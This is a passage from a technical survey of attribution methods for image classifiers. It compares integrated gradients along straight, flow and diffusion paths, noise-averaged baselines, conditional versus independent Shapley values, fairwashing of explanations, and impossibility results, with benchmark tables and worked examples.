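DDPath and DiffIG let the classifier influence the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* argues for choosing it independently, and takes its rule from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Among all flows that turn noise into realistic images, the method aims for the one with the least kinetic action, which is the average squared speed of the images:

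$$\mathcal{A} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

The method then assigns credit with the ordinary path formula. The paper proves that no other formula meets its conditions for a fixed path. The proof uses the rate at which a pixel adds to the score:

$$h_i(t) = \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)$$

The conditions include completeness, linearity, independence from the speed of travel, and zero credit for a pixel whose rate is always zero. A pixel's credit must also depend only on its own rate. Suppose another score function has the same rate $h_i$ for pixel $i$ and a rate of zero for every other pixel. The other pixels get no credit, so by completeness pixel $i$ gets the whole change in that score, $\int_0^1 h_i(t)\,dt$. Pixel $i$ has the same rate under the original score, so it must get the same credit there, which is the path formula.

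The theorem assumes that such a second score function exists, which can fail if the path crosses itself. The condition that credit depends only on a pixel's own rate is also strong, since it rules out any smoothing that shares credit between neighbours. The theorem doesn't determine which path to use, so the paper relies on least action, which it presents as a principled choice rather than the best one for every purpose.

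### Stability across seeds

Two flow models trained from different random seeds can give different maps for the same photograph. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* measured this variation across three seeds, with and without Reflow.

| Training | Kinetic action | Structural similarity of maps | Rank correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 3,179 | 0.716 | 0.662 |
| With Reflow | 3,007 | 0.911 | 0.882 |

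The maps agree much better after Reflow, although the action falls by only 5%, a drop smaller than its reported spread of about 300. Reflow changes both the recovered noise images and the paths, so the extra agreement may come from either change. The flow model introduced the disagreement that Reflow reduces, since IG from a black image uses no random seed.

In a test with an exact solution, Reflow brought the action close to its minimum, as intended. The task was to move one ten-dimensional bell-shaped distribution onto another, and the action was 22% above the minimum after one round of training and about 0.2% above it after Reflow. Photographs are far more complicated, and the paper does not claim that Reflow finds the optimal flow for them. Its main image benchmarks used models without Reflow, so those results do not benefit from the gain in stability.

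In these benchmarks, the flow path had the lowest structure-aware total variation of the path methods on CIFAR-10. On CelebA-HQ faces, its total variation was similar to that of a diffusion path. Faithfulness on the faces hardly differed between methods. When deleted pixels were set to zero, deletion scores were 0.188 for IG, 0.184 for the flow path and 0.175 for the diffusion path, while scores for individual images varied by about 0.3.

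The flow paths were also nearly straight. They were 2.3% longer than the straight line between their endpoints on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% longer on the faces, compared with 5.9% and 4.7% for the diffusion paths. But a smooth arc 2.3% longer than its chord curves away from it by up to about a tenth of the chord's length, so the gradients along the flow path and the straight line could still differ.

### The flow path against a straight line

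The paper checked this on part of CIFAR-10. It kept the noise image the flow model had recovered for each photograph and ran ordinary IG along a straight line from that noise image to the photograph.

| Method | Deletion, black fill | Deletion, blurred fill | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, original baseline image | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Flow path from the recovered noise | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
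| Straight line from the recovered noise | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

The straight line has better deletion scores and the flow path has a slightly better insertion score. The paper concludes that the curvature gives no consistent advantage and that the gain over the original IG comes from the choice of noise image.

This agrees with the theory. Let $D = x - x'$ be the difference between a photograph and its noise image. The action of a single path is

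$$\int_0^1 \lVert D + \xi'(t)\rVert^2\,dt = \lVert D\rVert^2 + \int_0^1 \lVert \xi'(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

The cross term disappears because $\xi$ starts and ends at zero. The action is therefore smallest when there is no deviation, so the path is a straight line at constant speed.

Each noise image must still be paired with a photograph. Suppose two one-pixel noise images have values 0 and 1, and two photographs have values 2 and 4. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 4 gives a total squared distance of $4 + 9 = 13$, while the opposite pairing gives $16 + 1 = 17$. Optimal transport picks the pairing with the smaller total. Under standard conditions, the straight lines between optimally paired images do not cross partway, so a single velocity field can carry every image along its own line.

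Exact transport with squared distances therefore reduces to IG from a matched noise image, as both papers acknowledge. Curved paths in a learned flow are a sign that it has not reached the optimum.

Low action is also a poor sign of a good map. If an image moves along the straight line but has covered only $t^2$ of the distance at time $t$, its action rises by a third, because $\int_0^1 (2t)^2\,dt = 4/3$, while the attributions stay the same. Kavak and Wachinger add that nothing connects the action with what the classifier uses.

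### An experiment with the generator removed in stages

The same-endpoint test still needs a flow model to find the noise image. Kavak and Wachinger removed the generator's contribution in steps, using the flow model PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. First, to isolate the effect of the path, they kept the recovered noise image but drew a straight line from it. Next, they shuffled the noise images so that each photograph was paired with one recovered from a different photograph. Finally, they dropped the generator and drew a straight line from ordinary random noise, either once or sixteen times, averaging the sixteen maps.

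The benchmark covered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 photographs of pets and 1,020 of flowers, all correctly classified. The classifiers were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, PVT-v2-B2, giving six combinations of dataset and classifier. Kavak and Wachinger compared fifteen attribution methods on nine measures: five of faithfulness, three of localisation and one of the similarity between maps for two classes. The table shows averages over the six combinations. Expected Gradients averages IG over baseline photographs taken from the dataset.

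| Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Monotonicity correlation | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline image | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.203 | 0.612 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.478 |
| Flow path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.277 | 0.585 |
| Flow noise, straight line | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.241 | 0.546 |
| Flow noise, shuffled, straight line | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.251 | 0.529 |
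| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.231 | 0.613 |
| Diffusion noise, straight line | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.230 | 0.572 |
| Diffusion noise, shuffled, straight line | 0.127 | 0.342 | 0.252 | 0.549 |
| One random noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.245 | 0.527 |
| Sixteen random noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.400 |

Both generated paths score far better than IG from black on deletion, but a control with one random noise image scores better than either of them on both deletion and insertion. The improvement over IG from black is therefore not strong evidence that the generators help.

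Kavak and Wachinger also ran paired tests on the individual photographs. They made 48 comparisons for each generator, one for every available combination of setting and measure. The localisation comparisons exclude the flower photographs, which have no outlines.

| Change | Generator | Change was better | No clear difference | Change was worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path | Flow | 10 | 25 | 13 |
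| Straighten the path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffle the noise images | Flow | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffle the noise images | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Use one random noise image instead | Flow | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Use one random noise image instead | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

### How much the path mattered

For the flow model, curvature has small effects in both directions. Of the 48 comparisons, 13 favour the flow path, 10 favour the straight line, and 25 show no difference. Kavak and Wachinger stress the 35 that show no difference or favour the straight line.

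The flow path's clearest advantage is on monotonicity correlation, which checks whether groups of pixels with higher attributions also change the output more. It beat the straight line in all six settings and random noise in four. The straight line won on class similarity in all six settings, meaning that its maps for two different classes were less alike. The results support the conclusion that the flow path gives no consistent gain, but they don't show that it does harm.

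The diffusion path looks harmful, since straightening it improved both deletion and insertion in all six settings. Some of the improvement may come from reduced numerical error, because a sum over about 100 steps is less accurate on a strongly curved path than on a straight one. The test changes both the path's shape and this error, so it can't separate their effects.

### How much the matched noise mattered

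Shuffling the noise images among the photographs lowered the deletion AUC, an improvement, in all twelve tests, six for each generator. If matching each photograph with its own noise image helped, shuffling should have made the maps worse. The matched noise did better in only seven of the 96 comparisons, four on faithfulness measures and three on a localisation measure. Shuffling may have helped because the recovered noise keeps faint traces of its photograph, while a baseline image should carry no signal of its own.

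Kavak and Wachinger regard this as a refutation of the claim that matched noise images improve explanations. It is strong evidence against the claim for the two generators they tested, but neither computes the exact optimal pairing, so a better approximation to optimal transport might still produce more useful matches. Explanations of photographs would have to improve quite a lot to justify the extra computation, since recovering one noise image took 200 evaluations of the flow model or 100 of the diffusion model.

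### Localisation without explanation

The benchmark also shows why a single measure would have been misleading. Guided Backpropagation's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 84% of cases, compared with 71% for IG. But its maps for the correct class and for a random other class had an average similarity of 0.980, where 1 means identical, and its attributions had almost no correlation with the classifier's response to removing pixels.

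Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, scored even higher on localisation, at 91%, with a class similarity of 0.860. On localisation alone, these two methods outperformed every generative path in the study. Kavak and Wachinger ran both only on the ResNet-50, so their averages cover fewer settings than IG's.

### A possible advantage for noise baselines

The gap between IG from black and the methods that start from noise may be partly due to the test. The faithfulness measures replace removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, the ImageNet mean is between −0.03 and −0.19 in the three colour channels, close to mid-grey. Random noise also averages to mid-grey. A map from a noise baseline therefore measures the effect of moving pixels away from grey on average, and the test moves them back to nearly the same grey.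 IG from black instead measures the effect of moving pixels away from black.

Kavak and Wachinger chose the mean colour so that the fill would not match IG's black baseline. This avoids a bias towards IG but may introduce one against it. The CIFAR-10 results in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* suggest that the fill matters. In the deletion test, a straight line from recovered noise improved on the original IG by 22% with a blurred fill, but by only 5% with a black one.

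IG from a plain mid-grey image would be a simple control, but the fifteen methods do not include it. For a linear classifier, it gives exactly the same map as averaging over infinitely many noise images. If it also scored close to 0.127 on deletion for real networks, even the noise would be unnecessary. The missing control should matter much less for the comparisons between generated and random noise, because all of those baseline images are centred near grey.

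### Averaging over many baseline images

Expected Gradients replaces a single baseline image with a collection $\mathcal{D}$, usually photographs from the training set:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D},\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The software draws a random photograph from the collection and a random point on the line between it and the input, computes the gradient at that point, and repeats. On average, the attributions sum to the input's class score minus the collection's mean class score.

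Kavak and Wachinger propose the same average with noise instead of photographs, and call it Expected Gaussian IG:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\, x'^{(m)}\big), \qquad x'^{(m)} = \mathrm{clip}(Z^{(m)}, -1, 1), \quad Z^{(m)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The clipping sets values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1, which affects nearly a third of all values. The method needs no dataset and no generator. If a photograph scores 12 for its class and the noise images score 1 on average, the attributions sum to 11.

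Averaging makes these maps less noisy. Each pixel's attribution contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a map from one noise image has that image's speckle. After clipping, a colour value in the noise typically differs from mid-grey by about 0.72. Averaging sixteen independent noise images reduces this difference to about 0.18. A generated path also starts from a single noise image, so its map has the same kind of speckle.

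Sturmfels and colleagues had already discussed averaging over noise images in 2020. Kavak and Wachinger add a comparison with generative paths, in which the version using sixteen noise images had the best average score on seven of the nine measures. Gradient times input scored higher on monotonicity correlation, and Guided IG scored higher on one localisation measure.

Its lead is less consistent in the separate settings. For the ResNet-50 on pets, the magnitude of the raw gradient had an insertion AUC of 0.396, compared with 0.299 for sixteen noise images. On flowers the scores were 0.221 and 0.155. But the raw gradient did much worse on deletion in both cases, so its higher insertion scores may reflect the known advantage of maps that reveal recognisable areas early.

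### Random baselines or random paths

Using sixteen noise images also takes sixteen times as many classifier gradients as using one. To test whether the extra computation would help as much if used for more paths instead, Kavak and Wachinger averaged sixteen stick-breaking paths from one fixed noise image.

| Method | Paths × steps | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
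| One noise image, straight line | 1 × 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| One noise image, stick-breaking paths | 9 × 11 | 0.114 | 0.398 | 0.613 |
| One noise image, stick-breaking paths | 16 × 100 | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.545 |
| Sixteen noise images, straight lines | 16 × 100 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

With equal computation, varying the noise image gave better average results than varying the path on every measure, and better results in 40 of 48 paired comparisons. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that path design is overrated.

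That claim is slightly too strong, because averaging random paths from one noise image already achieves about three-quarters of the improvement in deletion and nearly two-thirds of the improvement in insertion. When limited to about 100 steps, nine short stick-breaking paths beat the single straight line on both measures but did worse on class similarity. The path can matter, but in this experiment it helped when the method averaged over many random paths, and the improvement required neither a learned velocity nor a realistic intermediate image.

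### What the benchmark leaves open

Kavak and Wachinger did not run DDPath or DiffIG in their benchmark. They argue against both methods from the published formulas and ablations, while their experiment tests two plain generative paths with pretrained models. They also left out methods whose paths go through an autoencoder's latent space, such as Manifold IG and MA-GIG. The theoretical result does not cover those methods, because optimal transport in pixel space gives straight lines, but a straight line in latent space can decode to a curve.

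The study also does not cover counterfactual images, which random noise cannot replace. Kavak and Wachinger accept that generative models may be valuable for these images.

None of the nine measures covers noise or smoothness. Kavak and Wachinger judge from example maps that averaging sixteen noise images reduces background speckle, but they do not measure the reduction. The same-endpoint test on CIFAR-10 includes only deletion and insertion scores. A curved path may therefore produce a tidier map than a straight line from the same noise image, even where both maps are equally faithful.

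Kavak and Wachinger's disagreement with *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest. The revised version of *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* says that its measure of how closely a path follows the learned flow is not evidence of faithfulness, and that the ideal method reduces to IG. It still defends optimal transport as a principled way to choose the starting noise, and Kavak and Wachinger's shuffling test challenges that choice. Repeating the test with a flow after Reflow would bring it closer to the paper's ideal.

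Other 2026 work changes the path without a generator or random baselines. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, for example, uses a coarse-to-fine path that improved on IG when both started from the same black baseline image. The benchmark doesn't include this method, so it is unclear whether the path would still help after averaging over sixteen noise images. Testing this would require only the classifier.

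## Whether a map describes the classifier or the data

Generative models keep the images shown to a classifier realistic. But pixels in realistic images depend on one another, and a method that accounts for this dependence can assign importance to pixels the classifier does not use. Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. Much of the argument concerns Shapley values, which require an explicit choice about whether to account for the dependence.

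### Two ways to remove a pixel

A Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are pixels or regions, and $v(S)$ is the expected class score when only the pixels in the set $S$ are known. A pixel's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to $v$ over all the orders in which the pixels could be revealed. With two pixels there are two orders, so the first pixel gets

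$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

The values sum to the input's score minus the average score, which is a form of completeness.

To compute $v$, the unknown pixels need values. Independent replacement takes them from other images, regardless of the known pixels. Conditional replacement takes them only from images that match the known pixels:

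$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $f$ is the class score and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown pixels. An inpainter approximates conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

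### The case for realistic images only

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional replacement. They reason that training controls a classifier's behaviour only on realistic inputs, so independent replacement, which splices different images together, measures behaviour that training never controlled. They also hold that two classifiers with the same output on all real data should get the same explanation, even if their formulas differ.

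Their main test used 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector found these points without error. To count as correct, an explanation had to give its five highest scores to those five features. With independent replacement, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. With conditional replacement, far fewer were wrong.

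Independent replacement failed because it compared each outlier with many other outliers. Splicing mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers, and the detector flagged many of them. Frye and colleagues attribute the failure to the detector's uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs, but the detector may have been working properly.

They also explained a classifier of handwritten digits, and the conditional maps showed the pen strokes more clearly. For this they estimated $v$ in two ways. One used a VAE to fill in the missing pixels. The other used no generative model, and instead trained a network $g$ to predict the classifier's output from a partial image by minimising

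$$\mathbb{E}\left|f(x) - g(x_S)\right|^2$$

In this study, the direct network, which doesn't use a generator, estimated conditional values most accurately. Its error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0257 for the VAE and 0.0448 for independent replacement. It also needed about a tenth as many classifier evaluations as the VAE, but each new classifier requires a new direct network.

### The case for crediting only what the classifier uses

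*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends independent replacement on causal grounds. A classifier's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of one input, a researcher should set it directly and leave the others alone. Setting a pixel in a computer's memory does not change the other pixels, even if they always change together in the world. The other pixels should therefore keep their usual distribution, as they do under independent replacement. Conditional replacement mixes a pixel's effect with the effects of other pixels it helps to predict.

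Janzing and colleagues tested this on linear models, defining the true contribution of input $j$ as its weight times its distance from the average, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Independent replacement had smaller errors on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. But for a linear model, this "true contribution" is exactly the independent-replacement Shapley value, so the test was almost bound to favour independent replacement. Frye and colleagues' outlier test tends to favour the alternative, since its correct answer describes how a data point differs from the rest of the data.

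### Two pixels that are always equal

The earlier example of two pixels that are equal in every real image shows how the methods differ. The classifier's score is $x_1$, so it does not depend on the second pixel. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their average is 0, and the input is (1, 1), which scores 1.

With independent replacement, knowing only the second pixel leaves the first at its average, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. The first pixel then gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and the second gets 0. With conditional replacement, if the second pixel is 1, the first must be 1 too, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$. Each pixel then gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

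The table adds other methods and the earlier classifier $5x_1 - 4x_2$, which also equals $x_1$ on every real image. The generative methods use a perfect generator.

| Method | Map for $x_1$ | Map for $5x_1 - 4x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 and 0 | 5 and −4 |
| Occlusion with the value 0 | 1 and 0 | 5 and −4 |
| Shapley values, independent replacement | 1 and 0 | 5 and −4 |
| Path integral through realistic images from (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 5 and −4 |
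| Shapley values, conditional replacement | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Gradient projected onto the tangent space | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME with in-fills, all copies weighted equally | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| In-filling one pixel at a time | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Difference from the counterfactual image (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

In-filling one pixel at a time gives both pixels an attribution of zero because the inpainter restores each pixel from the other. For the same reason, FIDO's search for the smallest sufficient region could select either pixel.

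A path-integral map changes with the classifier's behaviour on unrealistic images, even though every image on the generated path is realistic. This happens because the derivative with respect to a pixel measures the effect of changing that pixel alone, and such a change immediately takes the image off the data manifold.

No method can satisfy both sides and also satisfy completeness. The classifiers $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same score on every real image, so a method that uses only realistic images must give them the same map. The dummy property requires the second pixel to get zero in the map for $x_1$ and the first pixel to get zero in the map for $x_2$. The shared map must therefore be (0, 0), but completeness requires its values to sum to 1.

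Conditional Shapley values do not satisfy the dummy property. Path integrals satisfy both it and completeness, but depend on the classifier's behaviour off the manifold. In-filling one pixel at a time does not satisfy completeness. Papers can call all three methods "on-manifold", so readers cannot tell from the label which guarantees a map has.

### Which question the user is asking

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know what would change that model's decision. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set up to ten of the top features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much more with the independent ranking. This result was almost guaranteed,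 because in a linear model a feature's independent Shapley value is the amount the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

A biologist may care more about which genes affect a disease than about the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than independent values did, because they assigned some of the credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

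Chen and colleagues got much the same effect by training the model with a penalty that makes it spread weight over correlated genes. Independent values then also found more of the true genes. Training took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Gradient penalties do something similar for image classifiers, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

Frye and colleagues accept that conditional values tend to describe the data rather than the classifier. If a classifier's probabilities are perfect, $v(S)$ is the true probability of the class given the known pixels, so the map no longer depends on the particular classifier. They checked this on survey data by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of ten features. The gain in accuracy from each feature agreed with the conditional values of one fixed model. Conditional maps are therefore useful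 for finding where an image carries information about a disease, but poor for finding out how two accurate classifiers differ.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining only the classifier's function is not enough for most practical purposes. They point to suppressors, which are inputs that carry no information about the answer but help the model cancel a disturbance in other inputs. Suppose a lesion pixel $x_1$ has the value $y + l$, where $y$ indicates disease and $l$ is the lighting, and a background pixel $x_2$ has the value $l$. The classifier $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. When $y$ and $l$ are both 1, independent replacement gives the lesion pixel an attribution of 2 and the background pixel −1. This map is faithful to the classifier, but a doctor could easily take the −1 to mean that the background contains evidence against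 disease.

Conditional replacement doesn't solve this. If $y$ and $l$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean 0, then at $y = 1$ and $l = 0$ conditional replacement assigns ¾ to the lesion and ¼ to the background. To interpret either map correctly, readers need to know how the pixels are related in the data.

### Altering a classifier to change its map

Sensitivity to off-manifold behaviour creates an opportunity for deception. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier there is another with identical output on all real data and a gradient map close to any chosen target. If the data manifold has $d$ dimensions and the image has $D$ values, the mean squared difference from the target is at most

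$$\frac{d}{D}$$

on a scale where no single difference exceeds 1. For 150,528 colour values and, say, 1,000 directions of realistic change, the limit is below 0.007. The new classifier keeps the old derivatives along the manifold, and its derivatives in all other directions can take any value. The theorem also covers gradient times input and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network.

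One example is a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because the term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks irrelevant. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space gives about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03 for both versions of the model. This exposes the discrimination.

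But the original and altered models do differ. If the tax rate rose to 0.41, the altered model's effective weight on income would fall from 0.1 to −9.9, and its decisions would change completely. This danger is visible in the raw gradient but not in the projected one. Behaviour off the current data manifold matters to a developer who expects the data to change.

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues train the altered classifier $\tilde g$ to match the original's outputs and a target map $R^*$ at the same time:

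$$\min_{\tilde g}\; \sum_x \lVert g(x) - \tilde g(x)\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_x \lVert R_{\tilde g}(x) - R^*\rVert^2$$

They report that the altered networks also keep approximately the same outputs on test data.

Frye and colleagues did a similar manipulation with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned over \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. The independent Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values of the two networks stayed similar.

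Frye and colleagues regard the zero as concealment, since the predictions are nearly as biased as before. By Janzing and colleagues' standard, the zero is correct because the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex, though it can infer much the same information from other entries. An auditor may need both values, one to show whether changing the entry would change the prediction and the other to show whether the predictions still vary with sex.

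Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index as an input. Conditional replacement still credited body mass index because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They suggest using this effect to detect proxies for sensitive features, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis can find such proxies too.

### What a generative model can hide or add

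An inpainter can hide a shortcut by redrawing it, as with the snow behind the huskies, and how much it hides depends on what it has learned. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a photographer's watermark, giving "horse" a probability of 0.9 when the mark is present and 0.1 when it is absent. Covering the mark with grey lowers the probability by 0.8. An inpainter trained on the same photographs may have learned that 95% of horse pictures carry the mark, and so redraw it 95% of the time. The average probability is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the watermark's score is only 0.9 − 0.86 = 0.04.

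An inpainter trained on photographs without watermarks would fill the region with plain grass, and the mark would get its full attribution of 0.8. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the inpainter's training data. A developer who wants to find shortcuts should therefore prefer an inpainter that was not trained on the classifier's training set, even if its in-fills match that set less closely.

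Shapley values reduce this problem but don't remove it. If 10% of all photographs carry the mark, the average probability with everything hidden is 0.18. Conditional Shapley values then give the watermark 0.38 and the horse 0.34. The watermark is visible in the map again, but the horse gets nearly as much credit, even though the classifier never uses it.

An imperfect generator can also move credit around gradually. In the two-pixel example, suppose the generator sees that the second pixel is 1 and predicts an average of $q$ for the first, instead of 1. If the first pixel is known, the score is still 1, so the conditional Shapley values are

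$$\phi_1 = 1 - \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{q}{2}$$

A perfect generator has $q = 1$ and splits the credit equally between the two pixels. A generator that has learned only part of the correlation, with $q = 0.6$, gives them 0.7 and 0.3. One that has learned nothing gives them 1 and 0, the map that Janzing and colleagues consider correct. The classifier ignores the second pixel, so that pixel's score reflects only what the generator has learned about the data.

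Researchers could measure this bias directly by planting a watermark in a classifier's training photographs and comparing inpainters trained with and without the watermark. Frye, Chen and their colleagues ran their tests with known answers on tables of data, where the correlations are much simpler than in photographs.

### Replacing pixels independently near the data

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It replaces the unknown inputs independently, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but ignores the model's behaviour outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ around the data. A separate classifier learns to recognise inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$. The user can define the region by data density or by the share of the data it should contain, so the method needs no model that generates images.

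The width of the region determines whether the result is closer to a description of the classifier or of the data. In the two-pixel example, let $\mathcal{Z}$ contain every image whose pixels differ by at most $w$, and average the score over the replacements that fall inside it. If the second pixel is 1, the first can lie between $1 - w$ and 1, with an average of $1 - w/2$.

| Width $w$ | Map for $x_1$ | Map for $5x_1 - 4x_2$ |
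|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| 1 | ¾ and ¼ | 2¾ and −1¾ |
| 2 (no restriction) | 1 and 0 | 5 and −4 |

At a width of 1, the ignored pixel still gets some credit, and the altered classifier still distorts the map, though less than without a restriction. The compromise reduces both problems, but it adds a setting that a paper would have to report for readers to interpret the map.

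### What complete and linear maps cannot reveal

Attribution maps have a further limit even when the generator is perfect and the classifier was not designed to mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and Shapley values with independent replacement have both properties.

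A positive attribution doesn't show whether brightening a pixel will raise or lower the score. For example, a single pixel with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 could have either of two score functions. The first rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both cases, but brightening it near the input raises the first score and lowers the second. The raw gradient at the input shows the direction, since it is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

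The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user looks at a pixel's attribution and applies any rule to decide which of two local behaviours the classifier has. Let the specificity and sensitivity be the rule's worst success rates for the two behaviours. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so the rule can do no better than random guessing, for example by tossing a coin and being right half the time in both cases.

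The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of pixel values the user is asking about, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition for piecewise linear behaviour, but a set containing only linear models does not.

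Sarpong and Commey cite this proof as ruling out any method that meets a few reasonable requirements. Their summary is inaccurate, because integrated gradients (IG) satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem instead limits what a user can infer from the map such a method produces.

A more realistic path does not avoid the limit. The path matters only when pixels interact, so for a score that is a sum of one-pixel functions, paths from VAEs, diffusion models and flows are as uninformative about local behaviour as IG's straight line. The theorem may not apply to a counterfactual baseline image for pixels that the baseline hardly changes, because the baseline then puts no weight outside the range in question. It also doesn't apply to conditional Shapley values, which aren't linear in the theorem's sense because they give credit to pixels the classifier ignores. These values still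 don't distinguish $x_1$ from $5x_1 - 4x_2$, although the first pixel's local effect is five times as large in the second classifier.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might not produce worst-case classifiers, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, a complete and linear attribution had the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases, under mild conditions on the baseline.

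They then trained ten networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They tested whether each attribution method could tell if brightening a sampled pixel would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. IG and Shapley values did about as well as random guessing, but so did the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, those three local methods sometimes did much better. The image test covered only single pixels, so regions might be easier, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

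Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the classifier many times to answer it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An inpainter could reduce the number of runs by generating only plausible contents for the region, but the answer would then apply only to those contents.

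## Whether people understand a classifier better from cleaner maps

A map helps people only if they learn something true about the classifier from it. Researchers test this by asking participants to predict the classifier's output on new images, judge whether its predictions are correct, or look for a bias that the researchers planted. Many studies also ask participants which map they like or trust, but a person can like a map without learning anything from it.

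How useful a map is may depend on the question. Elisha and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights fur texture. It could help explain why a dog is a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but not why it is a dog rather than a cat.

Most of the controlled studies date from 2021 and 2022 and used ordinary gradient and perturbation maps. None of the studies below varied only the amount of noise in a map, or only whether a generative model helped make it.

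### Predicting the classifier's output

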